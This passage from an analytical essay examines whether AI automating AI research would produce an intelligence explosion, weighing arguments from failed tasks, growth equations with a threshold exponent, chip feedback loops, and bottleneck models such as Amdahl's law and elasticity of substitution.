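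The reply defeats the definitional version, since a machine that cannot make coffee might still design a better machine. But it does not show that AI research is easy to automate. A one-line idea may still be very hard to find, because researchers have to pick it out from a great many others that don't work. Aschenbrenner concedes that the last 10% of a researcher's job might be particularly hard to automate, but guesses that the resulting delay would be only a couple of years. Someone who thinks the delay would be much longer can accept the rest of the reply and still doubt the forecast.

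### Failure as a sign of a missing capacity

Failing a task could matter even if the loop doesn't require that task. A system that solves difficult problems but fails a trivial one may never have been reasoning, and may also fail at research once the problems become unfamiliar.

Dolgikh (2024), in *The Trap of Presumed Equivalence*, gives a reason for thinking so. He holds that a system with genuine general cognition succeeds fairly uniformly across the situations it meets, so a slight change to a question should not make it fail. In a prompt without punctuation, he told a GPT model that jax is less than vax and bax is more than vax, and asked whether bax is less than jax. The answer is no, but the model could only discuss what the grammar might be. He describes this as a quick experiment with no statistical weight. He does not support the failed-task argument as a whole, because he also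 argues against judging artificial intelligence on a human scale and thinks it could diverge further and further from human intelligence.

Roitblat adds that a correct answer doesn't show how a system reached it. One of his examples is a checkerboard missing two opposite corners, both red. The problem is to determine whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. A computer can try every arrangement and find that none works. It can also use the fact that every domino covers one red square and one black one, so 31 dominoes can't cover the remaining 30 red squares and 32 black ones. Both methods give the right answer, but only the second transfers immediately to a larger board. Roitblat says that people who infer general intelligence from a high score are affirming the consequent, since a system could also have achieved that score by memorising answers or using a method that works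 only on that test.

This is a good argument against trusting high scores, but it also makes low scores harder to interpret. If success does not reveal the system's method, a system that fails may still have the capacity being tested. It may have misread the format of the question or lacked a tool that a person would have had.

It is also unclear how much the self-improvement loop depends on how a system solves problems. Roitblat grants that if we want a computer to play chess or find cancer in a scan, we do not much care whether it works as a person would. AI research seems to be partly like this, because an improved training method is useful however the system found it. How the system works would matter more in later rounds, when a system that relied on resemblance to past research might run out of familiar problems.

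Roitblat's second complaint is about what he calls anthropogenic debt. In his view, current models succeed because people have already done the hard parts of the problem. He lists seventeen things that people contribute, including the training data, the number of layers, the optimisation method and the measures of progress, and only one that the machine contributes, which is adjusting its parameters. But most of that list describes what AI researchers do. A system that automated AI research would take over those jobs, and Ord's examples show that AI has already helped with some of them. Researchers can find out how much of this work AI can do by giving it the work, which is more direct than testing its general intelligence.

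### Strange intelligence and human narrowness

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that an absurd mistake does not show that an AI lacks a capacity. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange" because AI combines superhuman ability at some things with errors that few people would make, sometimes within the same field.

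Their main example is the adversarial image, a picture altered so slightly that people see no difference, but a computer program now puts it in the wrong category. Critics concluded that such programs understand nothing. In 2019, however, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that the programs were responding consistently to features of the image that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which fool almost everyone but lead no one to deny that people are intelligent. They conclude that failing one task, or a small range of tasks, is not evidence that a system lacks general intelligence. Likewise, they argue that a high score on an IQ test does not show that a machine has the other abilities that tend to accompany a high score in people.

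This is convincing about isolated mistakes but much less convincing about a system that fails dozens of unrelated tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves treat generality as a matter of how many goals a system can achieve in how many environments, so widespread failure must count against a system's generality.

They also deny that a system's strengths and weaknesses can be combined into one meaningful score. One way of weighting the tasks might put a system's intelligence at 3.56, while another, equally reasonable one gives a very different result. If so, an overall pass mark for general intelligence is arbitrary. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that the idea of exponential growth in intelligence also needs a single scale, so the lack of one is a problem for believers in an explosion too. A believer can instead predict growth in something narrower and easier to measure, such as skill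 at AI research, but then has to explain why growth in that skill would improve the other abilities.

Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two colleagues go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* and deny that people are general either. They argue that people are good at what evolution prepared them for and cannot see how much lies outside it. The paper's example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time but loses to programs that are not particularly difficult to write. They say Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has enough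 of these, so in practice people handle a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The failed-task argument can still hold even if people are not universal problem solvers. It requires only that people have whatever AI research takes, which is true because people do AI research, and that machines lack it.

The same authors' case for specialisation is a bigger problem for this argument. They argue that, with limited resources, a system that concentrates on one field should beat one spread over many, and that an AI that folds proteins should not also have to fold laundry. They do not apply this to an intelligence explosion, but if they are right, the best AI researcher might be a machine that fails large parts of a broad test. Their preferred measure, how quickly a system learns new tasks, would be a better guide than a checklist, because research keeps producing tasks that nobody has listed.

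### Tasks that the loop needs

An intelligence explosion doesn't require an AI that can do everything, but failing at something AI research requires could still prevent one. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) observes that Bostrom defines superintelligence as covering virtually every domain, while the explosion depends only on the domains involved in increasing intelligence. Prediction is one of them, so if a system cannot keep improving its own predictions, there will be no autonomous explosion.

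Benthall then considers an ideal predictor, which starts with a prior (the probabilities it gives to various hypotheses before seeing any data) and updates them as data comes in. There are four ways to improve it:

- It can calculate the update more accurately, until the calculation is perfect.
- It can calculate faster, until it reaches the limit of its hardware.
- It can start from a better prior, but the prior is whatever it did not learn from data, so it has no intelligent way to choose one.
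- It can get better data, but for that it has to interact with the world.

Benthall concludes that a system cannot set off an explosion just by rewriting itself and would need faster hardware and better data. He does not present the argument as decisive, and parts of it are weak. The limits on accuracy and speed matter only to a system already near them, and Benthall does not estimate how near today's systems are. His point about the prior applies to a predictor working alone. A system that builds a successor can train many small trial models, see which built-in assumptions work best, and give those to the successor. The point about data is harder to answer, because those trials also take time and computing power.

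Benthall's approach is still useful for sorting failures by whether the self-improvement loop needs the task. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six abilities that AI has not mastered: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. An AI doing AI research could probably manage without learning from video, and it could make up for poor data efficiency wherever it could easily run more experiments. But it would struggle to finish a project lasting several months if it could not plan or if it often made mistakes without noticing. Someone forecasting an explosion needs to know which of these abilities an AI lacks, and a broad test that combines all six into one score does not show this.

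Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that most research jobs depend on much more than abstract reasoning. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, looked at 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of them, including only one of the five most important. The other eight also required skills such as handling equipment, coordinating with other people, and keeping track of a long project. Epoch AI infers that by the time AI can do all of a researcher's job, it will be able to do most other jobs as well. If that is right, a system that fails a broad test badly is probably not close to automating research.

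But medical scientists are a poor model for AI researchers, since three of their five most important tasks involve toxic materials, tissue samples, or the effects of drugs and microorganisms. AI researchers work almost entirely on computers, as Aschenbrenner says. The demands that the two jobs do share, coordination and staying coherent over a long project, are serious.

Even if AI fails at a needed task, recursive self-improvement is still possible, because people can do that task while AI does the others. The loop would then go no faster than people could do their part, and how much that would slow it depends on the arithmetic of bottlenecks.

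### A loop with a narrow product

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) supposes that AI will fully automate AI research, but he denies that superintelligence in every domain would quickly follow. He argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that AI companies have no data for practising most tasks. The internet is full of writing about how to run a company, but it has hardly any step-by-step records of the work itself. Programming is an exception because the text of a program is the work. Reed's example is the card game Dominion, which has plenty of strategy advice online. Anthropic's model Claude writes well about the game but plays it poorly. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary without ever showing it a game.

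Learning more efficiently from data would not help where there is no data. Reed thinks simulation would not help either, because researchers cannot check a simulation's accuracy without access to the real task, and because some of the information does not exist yet. Nobody knows, for example, what millions of customers will prefer until they choose. An isolated data centre full of AI researchers would therefore raise its scores on its own tests without becoming much more capable in the outside world. The title of Reed's essay refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

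Chalmers suggested that a machine good only at programming could build another machine that understood biology. Reed would presumably ask how the first machine could know that it had succeeded. He considers a better version, in which the AI researchers invent a method of learning so quick that a system could master any field soon after leaving the data centre. He answers that they would need a wide variety of real problems to find out which method was best.

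This argument is persuasive for skills that people can judge only by slow real-world results, such as choosing a drug that will work or running a large company. It is less persuasive for mathematics, or for engineering problems where a computer can check most of a design. Reed generalises from how companies train AI now, which a million automated researchers would be trying to change, and he admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess.

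Chilson and Schwitzgebel reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They think people will probably keep outperforming machines at some things as long as their architectures differ. If they and Reed are right, the loop will not quickly produce Good's ultraintelligent machine. It could still produce a system far better than any person at AI research, programming and whatever else it can practise in isolation. People would disagree about whether to call that an intelligence explosion, but it would be strange to dismiss it as unimportant in practice. Reed does expect superintelligence, but he thinks it will arrive more slowly, as companies use AI throughout the economy and collect data from it.

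### How far one failure should move an estimate

Bayes' theorem shows how much weight a failed test deserves. The numbers in this example are invented. Let R be the claim that a certain system can do AI research alone, and suppose that before any testing we give R a probability of 0.30. After a failure, its probability is

P(R | fail) = P(fail | R) × P(R) / [P(fail | R) × P(R) + P(fail | not R) × P(not R)].

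First, suppose the system takes a broad test, which 80% of systems that can do AI research would fail, along with 99% of those that cannot. Then

P(R | fail) = 0.80 × 0.30 / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.70) = 0.24 / 0.933 ≈ 0.26.

The failure has hardly changed anything, because almost every system fails this test whether or not it can do research. Now suppose the system takes a test of AI research itself, which 10% of capable systems and 95% of incapable ones would fail:

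P(R | fail) = 0.10 × 0.30 / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.70) = 0.03 / 0.695 ≈ 0.04.

This failure is nearly decisive because capable systems fail 10% of the time in this case, compared with 80% in the other.

Much of the disagreement about the failed-task argument is over the 80% figure for how many capable systems would fail the broad test. Someone who agrees with Chilson and Schwitzgebel that abilities come in odd combinations will think it is about right, while someone who agrees with Epoch AI that research takes a very broad set of abilities will want a lower figure. If only 30% of capable systems failed the test, a failure would lower the probability of R to about 0.11.

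Several failures may also be only slightly stronger evidence than one. If a system failed ten broad tests for ten unrelated reasons, each with the original rates of 80% and 99%, the probability would fall to about 0.05. If it failed all ten because it reads diagrams badly, the failures would count as one piece of evidence, and the probability would stay at about 0.26.

Passing the broad test would be much more informative than failing it. With the original rates, 20% of capable systems and 1% of incapable ones pass, so a pass raises the probability that a system is capable from 0.30 to about 0.90. Roitblat says we cannot infer general intelligence from success. He is right that success does not prove it, and his worry about memorised answers is a reason to doubt the 1%. If memorisation let 20% of incapable systems pass as well, the probability would stay at 0.30 after a pass.

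### How long a failure lasts

All of this concerns a single system at a single time, while premise 4 is about systems that do not exist yet. Failures of this kind have often not lasted long. In 2012, researchers proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a test of common sense, in which a system has to work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. AI later reached 90% on it, and Zhan and colleagues report that people now consider it beaten. Researchers then made a harder version, Winogrande, designed to defeat systems that rely on statistical patterns in language. By 2025, according to Roitblat, ten models had scored above 85% on it. He doubts that they used common sense, but a prediction that machines would keep failing the test would still have been wrong.

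Zhan and colleagues argue that the failures they found will last. Performance on their measure improved steadily as models grew, and by extending the trend they estimated that a model would need 10²⁶ parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to work unsupervised on general language tasks. They say it would take 70 years of hardware progress to support a model that large. The estimate assumes that AI gets better only by getting bigger. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would be finding better designs and training methods, so we can't use a projection that holds the methods fixed to judge whether an explosion will happen.

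Some failures may also persist for years. Researchers described adversarial images in 2014, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel were still using them as an example of a blind spot in 2026. A defender of premise 4 would have to identify the failures that matter to AI research and show that they have persisted while systems improved at other things.

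## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

Chalmers thought his argument might depend largely on how much a better designer of AI improves the next system, but he gave no way to measure it. People who model the feedback loop mathematically turn it into a number. Ord describes the equation they commonly use:

dA/dt = k × A^r

A is some measure of AI ability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent r is the important number because doubling A multiplies dA/dt by 2^r.

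### Growth below and above the threshold

If r is 0, A rises by the same amount every year. If r is between 0 and 1, the yearly gains get bigger, but each doubling of A takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A becomes infinite in a finite time. The proportional growth rate is k × A^(r − 1), so Tadepalli's condition for an explosion holds only when r is above 1.

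Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. With r at 1.5, A after t years is 1/(1 − t/2)². The first doubling takes 0.59 years, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29. Each takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. A reaches 1,000 after 1.94 years and a million about 22 days later. With r at 0.5, A is (1 + t/2)². The first doubling takes 0.83 years, not much longer than with r at 1.5, but A takes about 61 years to reach 1,000.

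| r | First doubling | A reaches 1,000 | A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 years | 61 years | Never |
| 0.95 | 0.71 years | 8.3 years | Never |
| 1 | 0.69 years | 6.9 years | Never |
| 1.05 | 0.68 years | 5.8 years | After 20 years |
| 1.5 | 0.59 years | 1.94 years | After 2 years |

A reaches infinity in finite time if r is 1.05 but not if r is 0.95. Yet the first doubling times in the two cases differ by only nine days, and the dates when A reaches 1,000 are less than two and a half years apart. Near the threshold, which side r falls on makes little practical difference for a long time.

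The date at which A becomes infinite is a singularity in the mathematical sense. On a graph it is a vertical asymptote, a line that the curve climbs towards without crossing. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach this point. Researchers expect the equation to stop fitting earlier, and hope that it fits well until then. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a cautionary example from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population data. Their curve became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

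### From research effort to software

The growth equation doesn't explain where r comes from. Recent models derive it from an equation for technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ reflects how much researchers working at the same time repeat each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, doubling their number speeds up progress by only 41%. The exponent β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances, since people find the easy ones first. If β is 0.5 and technology becomes four times as advanced, the same researchers produce half the percentage growth they did before.

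If the number of researchers stays fixed, the exponent on A is 1 − β. This is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so growth is slower than exponential. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to a growing number of researchers.

The software version replaces the people with AI. Suppose AI can do AI research as well as people can, and let A be the efficiency of the software. If C is the stock of computers, the amount of AI labour is

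L = C × A.

Doubling the efficiency of the software lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β).

If C stays fixed, this is the growth equation again, with r equal to 1 + λ − β. r is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, meaning the extra researchers add more to progress than the growing difficulty takes away. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.3, r is 1.5. Swapping the values makes r 0.5. The same feedback loop can therefore produce a thousandfold gain in two years with the first pair of values, or in 61 years with the second.

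The research organisation Forethought illustrates the threshold with a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers.

- Suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18. Two researchers need three months for six papers, and four researchers need 4.5 months for 18. Progress slows down, which Forethought calls a fizzle.
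- Suppose instead that the second doubling takes three papers and the third takes 4.5. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months.

Improvements get harder to find in both cases. The number of researchers doubles with each doubling, so progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

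Forethought also uses the letter r, but for the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles, which is λ/β in Jones's notation. This r and the exponent in the growth equation pass 1 at the same point, but elsewhere they can be far apart. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.3, for example, the exponent is 1.5 and Forethought's r is about 2.7. Forethought's best guess for its r with hardware held fixed is roughly 0.5 to 2, a range that includes both a fizzle and an explosion.

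Progress can still be fast even if it slows down after full automation. If Forethought's figure is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would then become about 30 times as efficient in under a year. Forethought compared this very roughly with the yearly progress of the best AI systems at the time, including their gains from more and better chips.

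### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In the growth equation, anything faster than exponential becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of using a power of A. If the rate of progress is some other function f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞.

If this total is finite, there is a vertical asymptote. If it is infinite, A is finite at every date, however fast it grows.

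Ord's example is dA/dt = A × log A. The proportional growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, so growth is faster than exponential. But the integral of 1/(A × log A) is log log A, which rises without limit, so there is no vertical asymptote. If A starts at about 2.7 and time is in years, A reaches 15 after one year, 1,600 after two and 530 million after three. This growth fails even Tadepalli's condition, because each 1% increase in A raises the growth rate by a smaller percentage than the one before. A definition that excludes a 200-million-fold gain in three years is too strict for most practical purposes.

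This equation might apply if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number, perhaps because they learned a little from one another. Ord regards the equation as a narrow case, since small changes to the function produce either an asymptote or slower growth. He still thinks growth of this general kind is likely, because improvements take time to feed back.

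### Generation time

In a differential equation, every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, people have to train a new system or build a new chip before it can help with the next one. Ord compares this to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres apart, where the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. Those steps are short enough for a continuous equation to work well enough, but in AI each generation may take months or years.

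Suppose each generation takes one year and raises ability from A to A + A². If ability starts at 1, it rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five years. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A², ability becomes infinite after one year. With yearly generations it always stays finite, because only finitely many generations have finished by any given date and each has added a finite amount. This would still be true if the improvements were larger or the generation time varied, as long as the generation time never fell below some minimum above zero.

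Li and colleagues reach the same result with a continuous equation in which progress depends on ability a fixed time earlier. Any fixed delay, however short, prevents A from becoming infinite. If λ/β is above 1, A still grows extremely fast. In the long run, its number of digits is multiplied by λ/β each time the delay elapses.

To reach infinity, then, the generation time itself has to shrink towards zero. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the times that successive generations take. Ord's theorem is that A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

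- The Zeno condition: T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total, so that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time.
- The boundlessness condition: the gains in ability from all the generations add up without limit.

Exceeding one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Ord compares two imaginary loops. In the first, the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, for example, it goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits in about two years and a month. But A never becomes infinite in a finite time, because the total time taken, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … years, grows without limit. In the second loop, the nth generation takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A. Starting from 1 again, A is only about 3 after two years and a month, yet it is infinite after roughly a century. The theorem is correct, but whether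 growth has an asymptote is a poor guide to how much it would change the world in the meantime.

Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model meets both conditions. In it, AI takes over the research that makes computers faster. As in the speed explosion that Chalmers discusses, each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before, so if the first takes two years, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord points out that real chip research has needed more and more labour and money for each doubling, and that there are limits to how quickly anyone can produce a new generation of chips.

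If Solomonoff's generations cannot take less than a month, the asymptote disappears, but most people would still call the growth an explosion. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, so computers are 32 times as fast after nearly four years. Speed then doubles every month, which is ordinary exponential growth but multiplies speed by 4,096 every year.

It is therefore more useful to ask how short generations can get than whether they can reach zero. Forethought notes that the most powerful systems take months to train, which could slow or prevent a software explosion. But developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, they could cut each run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to improve the system. Forethought suggests that the length of training runs might eventually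 approach zero. Developers could also avoid retraining by improving the scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

Ord expects the generation time of each of these loops to reach some minimum. An AI might redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, but scaffolding is a small part of what makes AI better, and the gains would soon run out if the underlying model stayed the same. Designing better training takes months, and replacing the most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades. Ord is surely right that no generation time will reach zero, but neither he nor Forethought can calculate the minimum. The difference from Forethought's picture matters enormously if the minimum is six months, but hardly at all if it is a day.

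### The expected course of a real explosion

Ord combines the minimum generation time with a limit on ability and expects a real explosion to go through four phases:

- People do the research, and ability grows exponentially at the pace they can manage.
- AI does more and more of it. Generations get shorter and the growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
- The generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
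- Further improvement becomes harder as ability approaches a limit, and growth levels off.

The third phase depends on the assumption that each generation improves ability by a constant percentage. If each one added only a constant amount, growth would become linear once the generation time stopped falling.

The limit in the fourth phase could be below the highest intelligence possible. Even the best neural network might do far less than other designs could with the same computers, and even the best silicon chip might fall far short of what physics allows. The explosion might also run out of training data in some fields or stall because of a weakness in the system that started it. Different explosions could therefore end at different levels.

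Ord does not offer any of this as reassurance. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring as much progress as ten years did before.

### Narrow measures of ability

The equations contain a single quantity, A, and it matters a great deal what A measures. One difficulty is that the same record of progress can look linear or exponential depending on the scale. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic, so programs that gain rating points steadily are improving exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord shows that a vertical asymptote is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because if A becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm. This partly answers the worry, which Chalmers conceded, that the case for an explosion may fail if intelligence is measured on a different scale.

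A more serious difficulty is that a narrow measure can rise without limit while broader ability does not. Suppose a system gets one task in 10 wrong, then one in 100, then one in 1,000. The average number of tasks between mistakes rises tenfold each time, and becomes infinite if the system stops making mistakes. But the share of tasks it gets right rises only from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, and then to 100%. All of this can happen without the system getting better at anything else.

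Ord thinks that the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is somewhat like this. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The tasks are mostly routine professional work on a computer, and time horizons have grown at least exponentially in recent years. A system with an infinite time horizon could do tasks of this kind perfectly, however long they were. It might still lack creativity or be unable to keep learning from experience or to learn from few examples, because the tasks do not test these abilities. Another system could also solve much harder problems with much less computing power.

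Efficiency, which is A in the software derivation, may be narrow in the same way. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord doubts that unlimited computing power would be enough where no such check exists. Suppose efficiency rises a millionfold while the system still fails some part of a broad test, which is the mathematical form of the narrow-product version of the failed-task argument. A can explode without the system becoming better than people at everything, so the failure would not show that the feedback loop had stopped.

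### Loops that include chips

The software derivation keeps the stock of computers fixed. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) add two more feedback loops, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots produce more chips. They estimate how far each loop could raise effective compute (computing power adjusted for software efficiency) before hitting physical limits. They call these estimates very rough.

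| Loop | Main delay | Chance of accelerating by itself | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new system | 50% | 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print chips | 65% | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10⁵ times on Earth |

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate the loops in this order, with the earlier ones still running when the later ones start. A software explosion needs only the software loop. An AI-technology explosion needs the software and chip technology loops, and they give it a 75% chance of accelerating. A full-stack explosion needs all three loops, and they give it a 90% chance. These estimates assume that AI has already automated the work and that regulation or conflict does not interfere.

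Chip production gets the highest chance in the table because physical production is easier to double than discovery. If robots can make robots and factories, twice as many robots can make twice as many of both, and any improvement in their design raises output further. But this is also the slowest loop. In what Davidson and colleagues call the gradual scenario, progress begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only after a large industrial expansion. They think the transition to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days that Bostrom discussed is now very unlikely, because training takes months and computing power is limited.

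Aschenbrenner replied to sceptics that AI only has to automate AI research, so failures at robotics don't matter. That works for a software explosion. A full-stack explosion also involves the chip loops, and building and running chip factories takes a huge variety of physical and mental skills. Failures at robotics and many other tasks on a broad test are therefore relevant to it.

The gains in the table also don't translate directly into gains in ability. In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced a jump in ability about as large as the one from the language model GPT-3 to its successor GPT-4. If that continued, a 10¹²-fold gain from software would produce four such jumps. That might be enough to transform the world, but it would be far short of a trillionfold increase in intelligence.

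*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also models the rest of the economy, where higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, automating all software research and 5% of research in other fields led to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. It is safer to take this result as evidence that a little automation in other fields can strongly reinforce the software feedback loop than as a forecast of when a singularity would occur, because delays in building factories and laboratories would matter well before growth became infinite.

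### Assumptions behind the equations

These models can show what follows from given returns to research and which quantities people would have to measure to forecast an explosion, but they cannot show that AI will be able to do the research. The basic software derivation assumes that AI can already do this research. Studying whether a few tasks that resist automation would hold back everything else requires a different kind of model.

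The derivation also counts researchers but ignores how good they are. Tadepalli objects that, under the standard equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. This matters less if every AI researcher is already as good as the best human researchers, but growth in A is then only what Ord calls a labour explosion.

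Another assumption is that any number of researchers can usefully work at once. If λ is 0.5, a trillion times as many researchers make progress a million times as fast, so they finish a year's work in about 32 seconds. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he gives the example of a robot factory trying to raise its productivity. Productivity will not double in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers join the team, because they have to find, install and test improvements one after another. AI experiments have the same problem because many of their calculations have to wait for earlier ones.

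Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research can usefully go on at once. Better tools and coordination can raise this limit. If it rises at least as fast as the research effort, the usual result stands. If it rises more slowly than the research effort but faster than the technology itself, the explosion happens later. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people because they can share everything they know, but copies of one system tend to make the same mistakes. Hardly anyone has measured how quickly the limit rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

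Even knowing r exactly would not give an exact date for an explosion. Li and colleagues replace smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random, and more often as ability grows. The threshold for an explosion stays the same, but its timing depends on chance. In their illustrative case, the exponent is 1.39 and ability initially grows at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months. If each improvement raises ability by 1%, the explosion comes after 16.7 months on average by their formulas, with a standard deviation of 0.7 months. If each improvement doubles ability, the average is 19 months, with a standard deviation of 7 months.

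An explosion would also be hard to recognise while it was happening. Ord notes that monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% looks like the start of a curve with an asymptote, but if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, the curve would never have one. Whether growth becomes infinite depends on the whole future of the curve, so measurements over a limited period can't show whether it will without strong assumptions about the equation.

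Distinguishing acceleration from steady growth is easier, but it still takes time. Suppose each improvement in Li and colleagues' example raises ability by 10%, and an ideal observer sees every improvement arrive and knows in advance what steady growth and acceleration would each look like. By Li and colleagues' formula, the observer would need about 29 improvements to tell which was happening with a 5% risk of error. By then, ability would have grown about sixteenfold, and about two-thirds of the time before the explosion would have passed. Real observers would probably need longer, because they see only what companies decide to publish, such as papers and new models.

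## Models in which some tasks resist automation

The basic model of a software explosion starts when AI can do all of AI research. Suppose instead that AI does nearly all of it but fails at one part that everything else depends on. However good the system is at the other tasks, they cannot proceed until that part is done. This is the needed-task version of the failed-task argument, which is its strongest version.

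### How much one slow task can cost

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the simplest estimate. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks and AI makes nine weeks of the work instant. The project still takes one week, so it is only ten times as fast. If AI instead does that nine weeks of work ten times as fast, the project takes 1.9 weeks and is about 5.3 times as fast.

Thorstad uses the same arithmetic to argue that an explosion is unlikely, since one bottleneck can slow growth. He counts the component processes of an algorithm rather than the time they take. The two measures can give very different answers, because the one process that resists improvement might take a second or most of the day. He is right that one bottleneck slows growth, but a tenfold speedup would still be enormous, so ruling out an explosion also requires showing how large the slow part is and that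 it will not shrink.

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same mix of work. But researchers who are short of one input can often use more of another instead. For example, if they cannot run every experiment, they can think harder about which to run. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily they can do this. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, and people respond by using 2% more of it relative to the other, the elasticity is 2.

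A production function is a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. The usual one for this problem keeps the elasticity, σ, constant:

Y = [a × X^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − a) × Z^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here Y is output, X is the work that AI can do, Z is the rest, and a is the weight of the automated work. Let X and Z both start at 1, and let X become unlimited while Z stays where it is. If σ is below 1, the exponent on X is negative, so the first term shrinks to nothing and output stops at

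[1/(1 − a)]^(σ/(1 − σ)).

If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. The table shows what happens when automated work has nine tenths of the weight.

| Elasticity | Output if automated work doubles | Ceiling if automated work becomes unlimited | Ceiling if the freed workers also move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.59 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 1.86 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
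| 1 | 1.87 | None | None |

The last column assumes that people did all the work at first and can switch freely between tasks, so ten times as many end up on the remaining tenth. The top row of that column is Amdahl's law, in which the mix of work is fixed but whoever finishes the instant part moves straight on to the slow part. Whether the third or the fourth column applies depends on whether freed workers can relieve the bottleneck. Programmers who no longer have to write code can help interpret results, but they cannot make up for a shortage of computer chips.

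The ceiling depends heavily on σ, which is hard to measure. At elasticities of 0.5 and 0.8 the ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand. But if the automated work doubles, output rises by 82% in the first case and 86% in the second, and nobody measures research output precisely enough to tell the two apart. Economists have to estimate σ from modest changes in the past and then assume that it stays the same when one input grows a thousandfold. σ may also depend on how long people have to adapt. A laboratory that suddenly runs short of computing power can do little about it within a week, but in a year it might find methods that need less.

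### Weak links in research and in the economy

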